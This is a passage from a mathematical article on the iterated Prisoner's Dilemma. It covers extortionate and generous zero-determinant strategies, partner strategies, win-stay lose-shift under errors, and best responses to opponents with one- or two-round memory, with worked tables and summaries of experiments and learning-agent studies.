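Extortion did better only when the match was long and players knew their opponent was a program. In that group, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points per round, the payoff for constant mutual cooperation. When students played 500 rounds without knowing that the opponent was a program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over time.

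An earlier version of the study, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, reports the students' payoffs and cooperation rates. In the long matches against a known extortioner, the students averaged 1.70, 0.21 below the long-run payoff of the best response. They cooperated 78% of the time after the program had cooperated and 61% after it had defected, so they were much less likely than the students in Germany to answer defection with defection.

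Xu and colleagues also suggest why learning took so long. After mutual cooperation, a student could expect 2.08 points from cooperating and 3.77 from defecting. Defecting also earned more in the current round after every other outcome. The advantage of cooperating appeared only in the next round, when a student who had just cooperated could expect at least 1.61 points and one who had just defected could expect at most 1. A student had to compare points across rounds to notice this, and the program's random moves obscured the pattern.

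Wang and colleagues think that people demand less fairness from a machine, but the informed students may instead have complied because they saw no chance of bargaining. These students had learned that they faced a "fixed computer program", which suggests that refusing could not change its behaviour. The other students learned only that they faced a fixed opponent, which could have meant the same partner throughout. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who followed a fixed strategy.

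When both players are human, the extortioner can adapt as well:

- In D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In the other games, their attempts led to a breakdown of cooperation.
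- In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the partners of extortioners often defected, at a cost to themselves. The extortioners, some of whom could win a €10 bonus, did not become more cooperative in response. Without the bonus, they earned less than generous players in a group with no bonus on offer.
- In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. Those who used it to extort averaged 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not, and their partners averaged 16.1 cents.

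### Fixed players that make extortion unprofitable

Refusing an unequal split can benefit a player if the extortioner is the one that learns. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, study a fixed player facing an extortioner that adjusts χ to raise its own payoff. They call the fixed player unbending if the extortioner's φ has no effect on either payoff and the extortioner's payoff falls whenever χ rises. Against such a player, an extortioner that maximises its payoff moves χ towards 1, where the split is equal.

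The strategy (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) is an example with the usual payoffs. It is a zero-determinant strategy that keeps its own average above or below 2 by twice as much as the other player's. The extortioner enforces a line of its own, and the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross:

| Extortioner's χ | Extortioner's average | Unbending player's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
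| 3 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.05 |

While χ is high, the unbending player scores less than it would by always cooperating. At χ = 3, it averages 1.20 instead of 1.91. This loss continues for as long as the extortioner doesn't change. If the extortioner adapts and χ falls to 1, the unbending player ends up with 2.00, slightly more than it would get by complying.

The result also depends on which strategies the extortioner considers. If it could choose any strategy, its best response to this unbending player would be to always cooperate, which would earn it 2.63 and the unbending player 3.25.

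Chen and Fu also study learners that can choose any reactive strategy in the donation game. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, one of their unbending players is (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4). A reactive extortioner with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 0.6 after cooperation and never after defection. It averages 1.36 against this player, and would average 2 if it always cooperated after cooperation. Every small increase from 0.6 raises its payoff. Learning is harder for a learner that starts near always defect. If it never cooperates after defection, its payoff falls until its probability of cooperating after cooperation reaches 0.2, and rises only after that.

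Chen and Fu list win-stay lose-shift as unbending too, but with the usual payoffs it does not meet their definition. An extortioner gains by demanding more from it, averaging 2.36 at χ = 3 and 2.56 at χ = 10. Win-stay lose-shift does meet the definition in games where T + S < 2P, and Chen and colleagues note that it can outscore an extortioner in those games.

### Programs that found extortion by learning

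Press and Dyson derived extortion with algebra, and researchers later trained agents that arrived at similar strategies by trying to influence how another player learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts how its moves will change the other player's next strategy updates and accounts for those changes when updating its own strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that LOLA agents surprised researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, found zero-determinant extortion without being given it.

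Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, examined why the same idea produced both cooperation and extortion. Their agents used memory-one strategies with an extra probability for the opening move, and calculated their expected payoffs exactly. A "naive" learner improves its own payoff as if the other player's strategy were fixed. Agents that anticipated a naive learner's updates developed strategies close to extortion, even when they began by always defecting, and drew the learner into cooperating on unequal terms.

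When two such agents then played each other, their extortionate strategies became cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the same incentive that a naive learner faces, which is that a player can raise its own payoff by cooperating more with an extortioner.

Meulemans and colleagues also used this account to explain LOLA's results. LOLA agents that looked only a few updates ahead learned to cooperate with each other, while those that looked many updates ahead tried to extort each other and earned little. To confirm that these agents had learned extortion and not plain defection, Meulemans and colleagues froze the strategy of one that looked 20 updates ahead and trained a new naive learner against it from a random starting point. The learner ended up cooperating with this fixed opponent on unequal terms.

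## Generous opponents and win-stay lose-shift

Generous opponents sustain mutual cooperation and prevent the learner from averaging more than R. Win-stay lose-shift does the same if R is high enough and neither player makes mistakes. If the opponent sometimes errs, cooperating in every round is still the best response to a moderately generous opponent, but not to win-stay lose-shift. With the usual payoffs, it earns only half as much against win-stay lose-shift as the best response does.

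### Taking the larger loss

A generous zero-determinant opponent takes the larger share of both players' losses below R, whereas an extortioner takes the larger share of their gains above P. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) defines a generous player as one who earns less than the other player unless both average R.

The example here is q = (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which comes from a formula by Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. This opponent always falls twice as far below 3 as the learner does. It ties the change in its cooperation to twice the learner's shortfall minus its own, divided by 8:

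| Outcome (opponent first) | Learner's shortfall below 3 | Opponent's shortfall below 3 | Twice the first minus the second | Opponent's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | −2 | 3 | −7 | 1 − 7/8 = 1/8 |
| DC | 3 | −2 | 8 | 0 + 8/8 = 1 |
| DD | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 + 2/8 = 1/4 |

Over a long match these changes average zero, so the opponent's average shortfall is exactly twice the learner's, and the learner's is one third of the combined shortfall. The combined shortfall is never negative, because the players can't average more than 6 between them. The learner's shortfall is therefore never negative either, so the learner averages at most 3, and averages 3 only if the opponent does too.

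| Reply to (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cooperate except after mutual cooperation | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| Alternate | 2.69 | 2.38 |
| Always defect | 1.89 | 0.78 |

Always cooperating is one of several best responses because mutual cooperation, once it starts, continues for as long as the learner keeps cooperating. The learner's choices after other outcomes then make no difference. If both players open with cooperation, all eight deterministic replies that cooperate after mutual cooperation (p1 = 1) earn 3. After a different opening, the learner also needs a reply that leads back to mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat does this, but (1, 0, 0, 0) never cooperates again and earns 1.89.

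Stewart and Plotkin studied such strategies in the donation game, in a population whose members copy others with higher payoffs. They assumed weak selection, under which payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied. In a population of N players, no other strategy has an advantage in replacing a generous zero-determinant strategy if the other player's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's. For N = 100 this fraction is 0.51, so the generous player's shortfall can be almost twice the other player's. Except when populations were very small, simulated populations spent over 100 times longer near strategies that meet this condition than expected by chance.

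### Partners

Generous zero-determinant strategies belong to a wider class that Akin calls "good" and *Partners or rivals* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) calls partners. A partner is never the first to defect, and whenever it earns less than R, so does the other player. The learner therefore can't earn more than R against a partner, and earns R only if the partner does too.

A memory-one opponent that opens with cooperation and has q1 = 1 is a partner, for average payoffs, if

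(T − R) q3 < (R − S)(1 − q2)

(T − R) q4 < (R − P)(1 − q2)

With the usual payoffs, these conditions become 2q3 < 3(1 − q2) and q4 < 1 − q2. The example satisfies both, since 2 < 2.625 and 0.25 < 0.875.

Akin's proof uses the shares of the four outcomes. The learner's average differs from 3 by

2 f(CD) − 3 f(DC) − 2 f(DD)

Because q1 = 1, the opponent stops cooperating only after CD and resumes only after DC or DD. It must switch in each direction equally often, so (1 − q2) f(CD) = q3 f(DC) + q4 f(DD). Using this to replace f(CD) gives

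(1 − q2)(learner's average − 3) = [2q3 − 3(1 − q2)] f(DC) + [2q4 − 2(1 − q2)] f(DD)

Both brackets are negative for a partner, so the learner earns less than 3 unless the shares of DC and DD in the match are both zero. In that case, the share of CD is also zero, and the players cooperate in almost every round.

If an opponent with q1 = 1 is not a partner, at least one of two replies earns the learner R or more while the opponent gets less than R: always defecting, or cooperating except after mutual cooperation. Opponents on the boundary, where neither inequality is violated and at least one is an equality, limit the learner to R but can get less than R themselves when the learner earns R. The equaliser (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) and generous tit-for-tat with z = 1/3 are both on this boundary.

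Partners don't have to be generous. For example, the opponent (1, 0, 0, 0), which defects forever once either player defects, is a partner. But if the learner defects once after mutual cooperation and then cooperates forever, this opponent averages 5 and the learner 0. A generous zero-determinant opponent can never average more than R.

With discounting, Hilbe and colleagues show that a strategy is a partner only if the learner is also patient enough. The example remains a partner only if γ is above 16/21, or about 0.76. At lower values, the extra payoff from defecting first is worth more to the learner than the later loss.

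### When a generous opponent makes mistakes

Suppose the opponent plays the opposite of its intended move in a fraction e of rounds. At e = 0.05, the cooperation probabilities in the generous example become (0.95, 0.16, 0.95, 0.28), and mutual cooperation no longer lasts forever.

| Reply | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Always defect | 1.99 | 0.75 |

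Always cooperating now does better than tit-for-tat, because a learner that plays tit-for-tat retaliates after each mistaken defection, although this opponent would have returned to cooperation almost at once. The test for always cooperating gives k = 3 and confirms that defecting never benefits the learner overall. If the opponent is cooperating, a learner that defects gains 2 now and loses 2.36 later. If the opponent is defecting, the learner gains 1 and loses 2.03.

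Mistakes change the best response to some partners. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, note that nobody has found the full set of memory-one partners for simultaneous-move games with errors. They name generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift as strategies known to belong to it under suitable conditions.

### How win-stay lose-shift traps a cooperator

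Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. Its cooperation probabilities are (1, 0, 0, 1), so it cooperates exactly when the two players' last moves matched. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) called it Pavlov and reported that it was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations.

Without mistakes, and with both players cooperating in the first round, a learner that always cooperates gets a payoff of 3, and so does the opponent. With an error rate e, the opponent's strategy becomes (1 − e, e, e, 1 − e), and the learner gets 1.5 while the opponent gets 4.

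For example, when e = 0.05, the opponent cooperates for 20 rounds on average before it defects by mistake. That defection earns it 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting until it makes a second mistake. This also takes 20 rounds on average, so the opponent cooperates half the time. Lowering e lengthens both stretches equally, so the learner averages 1.5 however small e is, as long as it is above zero. *The Pavlov Strategy* also describes how win-stay lose-shift begins to exploit an unconditional cooperator after an accidental defection.

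Finding the best response is easy because this opponent reacts only to whether the last two moves matched. The learner needs one move for after a match and one for after a mismatch, which leaves four deterministic replies. These are the results at e = 0.05:

| Reply to (0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.77 | 2.99 |
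| Always cooperate | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Cooperate only after a mismatch | 0.38 | 4.66 |

Always defecting is the best response to win-stay lose-shift. When the opponent cooperates, it earns 0 and switches to defection. Both players then defect, and the opponent earns 1 and switches back. The learner therefore alternates between 5 and 1, an average of 3. A mistake makes the opponent repeat its last move, which is equally likely after cooperation and defection, so the average doesn't depend on the error rate e.

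### Why R has to exceed (T + P)/2

A win-stay lose-shift opponent that makes no mistakes punishes a defection for one round and then returns to cooperation, provided the learner also defects in the punishment round. The learner therefore compares T + P from defecting twice in a row with 2R from cooperating twice. With the usual payoffs, both equal 6, and Akin's conditions put win-stay lose-shift on the boundary at these payoffs. The learner can't average more than 3 per round against this opponent, but it can average 3 by always defecting, in which case the opponent averages 0.5.

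Mistakes break this tie in favour of defection. Each time the opponent defects by mistake, a learner that plays win-stay lose-shift earns 0 in that round and 1 in the next, when both players defect, instead of 3 in each. It therefore loses 5 points per mistake, while a learner that always defects loses nothing on average.

Raising R to 4 and leaving the other payoffs alone makes two rounds of cooperation worth 8, which is well above 6. At e = 0.05 the results are now:

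| Reply | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| Always defect | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Always cooperate | 2.00 | 4.50 |

The best response is to play win-stay lose-shift as well. The learner defects after the opponent's mistakes, because one round of mutual defection brings this opponent back to cooperation. A learner that keeps cooperating prolongs the opponent's defection.

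For any payoffs, the learner's average from win-stay lose-shift is

R(1 − e)² + Te² + (P + S)e(1 − e)

and its average from always defecting is (T + P)/2. As e approaches zero, the first is larger exactly when R > (T + P)/2. A realistic error rate raises the bar somewhat. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, R has to exceed 3.05 at an error rate of 1% and 3.26 at 5%. At R = 4, win-stay lose-shift remains the best response up to an error rate of about 18%.

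In the donation game without errors, the condition becomes that the benefit of cooperation must exceed twice its cost (b > 2c). At e = 0.05, b must exceed about 2.35c. Win-stay lose-shift can therefore be a partner in this game, but Stewart and Plotkin point out that it isn't generous. It can earn more than R by exploiting the other player, as it does here against a learner that always cooperates.

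### Cooperation after the opponent's own defection

An opponent that readily cooperates may still be a bad one to cooperate with unconditionally. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, each with 5% errors, have the same four probabilities in a different order:

| Opponent | q | Payoff pair, always cooperate | Payoff pair, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with errors | (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05) | (2.85, 3.10) | (2.85, 3.10), always cooperate |
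| Win-stay lose-shift with errors | (0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | (1.50, 4.00) | (3.00, 0.50), always defect |

Both opponents nearly always continue mutual cooperation and nearly always defect after the learner has exploited them. They differ only in q3 and q4, their responses after they have defected.

If q1 is close to 1, the opponent rarely starts defecting against a learner that always cooperates, but q3 determines how long it keeps defecting once it starts. At q1 = 0.95, this learner earns an average of 2.85 per round when q3 is 0.95, 2.73 when it is 0.5, and 1.5 when it is 0.05.

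The difference between q3 and q4 affects whether the learner should answer a defection with cooperation. Against tit-for-tat it should, because cooperation usually restores mutual cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift, however, will most likely defect in the round after a mismatch. If the learner also defects in that round, the opponent cooperates in the following one with probability 0.95, compared with 0.05 if the learner cooperates. Defection therefore brings both a higher immediate payoff and a more cooperative opponent in the next round, so the test for always cooperating fails.

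This problem stays hidden if the opponent never errs and both players open with cooperation. In that case q1 is 1, the opponent never defects, and q3 and q4 are never used.

### Strategies that are best responses to themselves

At R = 4, the best response to win-stay lose-shift is win-stay lose-shift. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, looked for every deterministic memory-one strategy that is a best response to itself. They had two learners take turns learning a best response to the other's fixed strategy, and asked where this process could stop with both using the same strategy. For each of the sixteen candidates, they solved Bellman's equation against an error-free copy of the candidate and checked whether the candidate made the best move after all four outcomes.

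Three strategies pass for a range of discount factors. The last two columns give those ranges for γ below 1, with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Strategy | Condition | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | Every γ | Every γ |
| (1, 0, 0, 0), known as Grim | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | Above 0.50 | Above 0.25 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Never | Above 0.33 |

With the usual payoffs, the condition for win-stay lose-shift holds only if γ is greater than 1, so only two of the three remain. A learner with γ below 1 should always defect against win-stay lose-shift.

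Always cooperate fails because the best response to it is to defect. Tit-for-tat also fails, except with exact payoffs at a single discount factor, although it is a partner when γ is above 2/3. Two tit-for-tat players that open with cooperation have no reason to change, because neither ever sees a defection. But Usui and Ueda also require the best move after outcomes that the players would normally never reach. At the usual payoffs and γ above 2/3, a learner should cooperate after tit-for-tat defects, whereas another tit-for-tat player would retaliate.

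Usui and Ueda checked their results with Q-learning in a game with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, where win-stay lose-shift is the best response to itself only if γ is above 2/3. Against a fixed win-stay lose-shift opponent, the learner learned to play the same strategy at γ = 0.9 and to always defect at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.9, cooperating again after mutual cooperation is worth only slightly more than defecting (40 versus 39.3).

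The Grim opponent was harder to learn about, because the learner's first defection ends mutual cooperation for good. At γ = 0.2 the best response is to always defect, but the learner ended up playing Grim because it had seen mutual cooperation too few times to estimate its value accurately.

In *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, Meylahn and Janssen (2021) extended the search to all 256 pairs of deterministic memory-one strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, they found no two different strategies that are best responses to each other after every outcome. So if two such learners settle on deterministic strategies, they both use the same one: always defect, Grim, or win-stay lose-shift.

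## An opponent that remembers two rounds

Tit-for-two-tats defects only when the other player has defected twice in a row. Here the opponent plays a noisy version, which cooperates with probability 0.1 if the learner defected in both of the last two rounds and with probability 0.9 otherwise. The learner's best response is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, so that it never defects twice in a row. The learner then averages 3.65 per round and the opponent averages 1.65.

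Tit-for-tat with a 10% error rate earns 3.2 against a learner that plays its best response, so the opponent loses almost half its payoff by tolerating a single defection.

### From sixteen states to four

One round has four possible outcomes, so two rounds have sixteen. Wang and Lin use these sixteen as the states of the learner's decision problem. After each round, the older outcome drops out of the state and the new one is added. Suppose both players cooperated two rounds ago and only the learner defected in the last round. If the learner now cooperates, the new state starts with the learner's lone defection and ends with either mutual cooperation (probability 0.9) or the opponent's lone defection (probability 0.1).

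This opponent ignores its own past moves, so the learner's last two moves are enough to define the state. In the table below, each pair of letters gives the learner's moves in two successive rounds, with the older move first.

| Learner's last two moves | Opponent's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff now from C | Expected payoff now from D | Next state after C | Next state after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
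| CC | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | CC | CD |
| CD | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | DC | DD |
| DC | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | CC | CD |
| DD | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | DC | DD |

Each row replaces four of the original sixteen states that differ only in the opponent's moves. The rows for CC and DC are identical, so the learner only needs to know whether it has just defected zero times, once, or at least twice in a row.

This is a case of a general result that Glynatsi and colleagues proved. If an opponent reacts only to the learner's last n moves, at least one best response is deterministic and self-reactive, meaning that it depends only on those same n moves. This leaves 16 candidates instead of 65,536 for n = 2, and 256 for n = 3.

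In a preprint of the same work, Glynatsi and colleagues illustrate the result with the opponent (0.37, 0.89, 0.95, 0.23). These are its probabilities of cooperating after the learner's last two moves were CC, CD, DC and DD. They matched it with many random strategies in the donation game, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Self-reactive strategies reached the same region of payoff pairs as strategies that depend on both players' moves. Strategies that use only the opponent's last two moves reached a smaller region. Against this opponent, the learner would earn an average of 0.11 per round by always cooperating, 0.69 by always defecting and 2.26 by alternating.

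### Six sequences to compare

In the four-state problem, the opponent's random draw affects the learner's payoff in the current round but not the next state, so the learner alone determines the sequence of states. Any long sequence can be broken into loops that visit no state twice, plus a few leftover rounds. There are six such loops, and no reply can have a higher long-run average payoff than the best of them.

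| Sequence the learner repeats | Learner's expected payoffs, in order | Learner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 2.7, 4.6 | 3.65 | 1.65 |
| C, C, D | 2.7, 2.7, 4.6 | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| D, D, C | 4.6, 4.6, 0.3 | 3.17 | 1.67 |
| C, C, D, D | 0.3, 2.7, 4.6, 4.6 | 3.05 | 2.05 |
| C | 2.7 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

Wang and Lin solved the sixteen-state problem with a software package and also found that alternating is best, but their average payoff of 2.67 is wrong for the opponent they describe. That opponent has a 90% chance of cooperating with an alternating learner in every round, so the learner earns an average of (2.7 + 4.6)/2 = 3.65. Always cooperating already earns 2.7, so the best payoff can't be 2.67.

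A less patient learner should defect more often. Always defecting is best when the discount factor γ is below about 0.27, repeating D, D, C is best between about 0.27 and 0.52, and alternating is best above that.

### Finding a reply can take more memory than playing it

To alternate, the learner only has to remember its own last move. But a learner that remembers one round may be unable to discover that it should alternate. After a defection, it can't tell whether it also defected in the round before, and the opponent's chance of cooperating is 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

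Suppose a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 uses only the last round as its state, currently alternates between cooperating and defecting, and rarely explores. The opponent then cooperates about 90% of the time whatever the last outcome was. To the learner, it looks like a player that ignores the learner's moves, and the best response to such a player is to defect.

The learner's estimates show the same problem. Under alternation, the discounted total is 37 when the learner is about to defect and 36 when it is about to cooperate. If the learner tries a second defection in a row, it estimates the total as 4.6 + 0.9 × 36 = 37, because its table has only one entry for the state after a defection. This is more than its estimate of 36 for cooperating, so it starts to defect repeatedly. The true value of the second defection is only 34.8, because the opponent will probably defect in the next round.

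Always defecting doesn't last either. The learner's estimate for it falls towards 14, while trying cooperation appears to be worth

0.3 + 0.9 × (4.6 + 0.9 × 14) = 15.8

The learner therefore starts cooperating again. A learner that uses its last two moves as the state avoids this problem because each of its estimates covers a single situation. Zhu and Lin note that a reinforcement learner needs at least the last K rounds as input when its opponent remembers K rounds.

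A one-round learner has this difficulty because it estimates the value of single moves. If it instead played each of its deterministic replies for a long time and compared the average payoffs, it would find that alternating is best.

### When playing the best response takes two rounds

Some opponents that remember two rounds also require the learner to remember two. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.65 instead of 0.1 after the learner defects twice in a row. Alternating still earns 3.65, and always defecting now earns 3.6, but repeating D, D, C earns 3.72. To play this sequence, the learner has to know whether it has defected once or twice since it last cooperated.

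The donation game is additive, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on its own move and another that depends only on the other player's. *Can I afford to remember less than you?* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025) shows that if the opponent in an additive game reacts to the learner's last n moves, the learner has a best response that uses only its own last n − 1 moves. Against an opponent that remembers two rounds, the learner therefore only has to compare always cooperating, always defecting and alternating.

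Their proof cuts long sequences into shorter ones. In the repeating sequence D, D, C, the learner defects after one of its defections and cooperates after the other. Swapping what follows the two defections splits the sequence into two loops, one that always defects and one that alternates between D and C. In an additive game, the swap doesn't change the total payoff. The average payoff for D, D, C is therefore one third of the payoff for always defecting plus two thirds of the payoff for alternating, so it can't be higher than both.

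The usual payoffs are not additive, because T + S = 5 and R + P = 4. With these payoffs, three rounds of D, D, C earn more than one round of always defecting plus two rounds of alternating. The difference equals the opponent's chance of cooperating after CD minus its chance after DD, or 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25 in the example. Lesigang and colleagues also note that their result fails if the opponent takes its own past moves into account.

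### Partners that look back two rounds

A learner can average 4 per round against error-free tit-for-two-tats by alternating between cooperation and defection, compared with 3 for always cooperating. The strategy is therefore not a partner, even though it is never the first to defect.

Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which opponents that react to the learner's last two moves are partners. Let p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD be the opponent's probabilities of cooperating, with the learner's older move first. In the donation game, the opponent is a partner exactly when

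p_CC = 1

(p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b)

p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b

The condition on p_CD and p_DC ensures that alternating between cooperation and defection earns the learner no more than always cooperating, and the condition on p_DD ensures the same for always defecting. In two rounds, an alternating learner receives b(p_CD + p_DC) and loses c once, while a learner that always cooperates earns 2(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the opponent's probability of cooperating can average at most 5/6 after a single defection and can be at most 2/3 after two. Only the average of p_CD and p_DC matters, so the opponent can forgive an older defection more often if it forgives a recent one less often, or the reverse.

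The usual payoffs require five limits, one for each sequence that contains a defection:

| Sequence that must not earn more than 3 | Limit |
|---|---|
| D | p_DD ≤ 1/2 |
| C, D | 3p_CD + 4p_DC ≤ 5 |
| C, C, D | 3p_CD + 3p_DC ≤ 4 |
| D, D, C | 4p_CD + 4p_DC + 3p_DD ≤ 7 |
| C, C, D, D | 4p_CD + 3p_DC + 3p_DD ≤ 6 |

These conditions follow from the general ones in the preprint by Glynatsi and colleagues, except that the preprint's last condition has p_CD where it should have p_DC. An opponent can pass every other test and still fail against the sequence C, C, D, D. Against (1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2), always defecting and C, C, D each earn 3, and alternating and D, D, C earn less. But C, C, D, D earns 3.04, so this opponent is not a partner.

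The rule is simpler for opponents that only count the learner's defections in the last n rounds. In the donation game, such an opponent is a partner if it always cooperates after no defections and cooperates with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b)

after k defections. With b = 3, c = 1 and three rounds of memory, the limits are 8/9, 7/9 and 2/3 for one, two and three defections. A longer memory lets the opponent be more lenient towards a single defection, but it doesn't raise the limit for a learner that always defects.

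### Longer memory and the evolution of cooperation

Glynatsi and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether partners would evolve. They started with a population of 100 players who always defected, then introduced random new strategies one at a time. Each new strategy either took over the population or died out, and a higher payoff improved its chances of taking over. The standard game was the donation game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Each run tested at least ten million new strategies, and players could react to the other player's last one, two or three moves.

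Cooperation rates rose with memory length when strategies could respond to the order of the other player's moves, but barely changed when strategies could only count cooperative moves. Cooperation was high only when partners were common.

Counting strategies can sustain cooperation once a population has adopted them, so the difference must be in how easily cooperation evolves. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that players benefit from remembering both when and how often the other player cooperated. The simulations don't show whether the trend continues beyond three rounds of memory.

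### Two-round strategies that are best responses to themselves

With the usual payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is not a best response to itself at any γ below 1, but a related strategy that remembers two rounds can be. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) analyses three deterministic strategies that are best responses to themselves after every possible history if γ is high enough. The last two columns give the required γ for T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0.

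| Strategy | When it cooperates | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Grim | Both players cooperated two rounds ago | Above 0.71 | Above 0.50 |
| Delayed win-stay lose-shift | The players' moves matched two rounds ago | Never | Above 0.58 |
| All-or-None | The players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds | Above 0.62 | Above 0.26 |

All-or-None succeeds at R = 3 because it punishes a defection for two rounds instead of one. A learner that defects once and then keeps defecting through the punishment earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating. Against win-stay lose-shift, a learner that does this earns 5 + 1 = 6 over two rounds, the same as for cooperating.

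The delayed strategies require a higher discount factor γ than the originals because they respond a round later. Two players who both use a delayed strategy are in effect playing two separate matches, one in the odd-numbered rounds and one in the even-numbered. Each match has a discount factor of γ², so γ² has to exceed the limit for the original strategy.

Ueda derived a condition that any deterministic two-round strategy must meet to be a best response to itself, which leaves 2,048 candidates out of 65,536. He did not check all 65,536 strategies, so there may be successful ones besides these three.

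### Does it help to remember more than the opponent?

A learner that knows its opponent's fixed strategy gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the opponent does. Ueda proves this for discounted payoffs with a short argument based on Bellman's equation. Suppose the learner remembers three rounds and the opponent two. The expected payoff from a move in the current round depends on the opponent's chance of cooperating, which depends only on the last two rounds. After the move, the new round replaces the oldest of the three in the learner's memory, so the next state doesn't include the oldest round. The oldest round therefore has no effect on the value of either move, and the learner can forget it. If the learner remembers more rounds, the same argument can be repeated until its memory is as short as the opponent's. Extra memory can still help against an opponent drawn at random from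 several strategies.

Ueda also shows that if the opponent ignores the older round after a particular outcome in the latest round, the learner can ignore it after that outcome too. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, ignores the older round whenever the learner has just cooperated.

Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, in *Should I Remember More Than You?*, extend the result to opponents whose memory isn't limited to a fixed number of rounds. Such an opponent reduces the history to a summary and chooses its move, possibly at random, based only on that summary. If the summary is recursive, meaning that the opponent can update it using only the old summary and the latest moves, the learner has a deterministic best response based on the same summary. If the number of possible summaries is also finite, one such response is best for every discount factor close enough to 1 and for average payoffs.

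The last two rounds form a recursive summary. Tit-for-two-tats needs only the number of times in a row the learner has just defected, capped at two, which is also a recursive summary. This count has three possible values, so a learner that tracks it can play a best response. The result also covers opponents such as one that defects forever after a single defection.

The result can fail when the summary is not recursive. Levínský and colleagues give an example in which the learner can earn a point in round 2 by playing move 1 in round 1, and another point in round 4 by playing move 2 in round 3. It earns nothing in any other round. The opponent's summary is the same before rounds 1 and 3, so a learner that uses only this summary must play move 1 with the same probability x in both rounds. Its discounted total is

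γx + γ³(1 − x)

A learner that also keeps track of the round number can earn both points, for a total of γ + γ³.

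## An opponent drawn at random from several

A mixture of strategies is an opponent that picks one strategy by chance before the match and keeps it to the end. The learner knows the possible strategies and their probabilities, but not which one it faces, so remembering more rounds than the opponent does can now help.

### The eleven-player tournament

Wang and Lin describe a tournament in which a learner plays ten opponents separately and must use the same memory-one strategy against all of them. Nine opponents play (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), called the reciprocator here. The tenth plays (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6), called the pushover because it cooperates more often after the learner defects than after the learner cooperates. The learner's score is its average over the ten matches, which equals its expected payoff against one opponent drawn at random from the ten.

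| Reply | Payoff pair against the reciprocator | Payoff pair against the pushover | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (1.87, 1.87) | (2.21, 2.21) | 1.901 |
| Always defect | (1.67, 0.83) | (4.00, 0.25) | 1.900 |
| Always cooperate | (2.00, 3.67) | (0.75, 4.50) | 1.875 |
| (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) | (1.89, 2.84) | (3.12, 1.38) | 2.015 |
| Best response to each | (2.00, 3.67) | (4.00, 0.25) | 2.200 |

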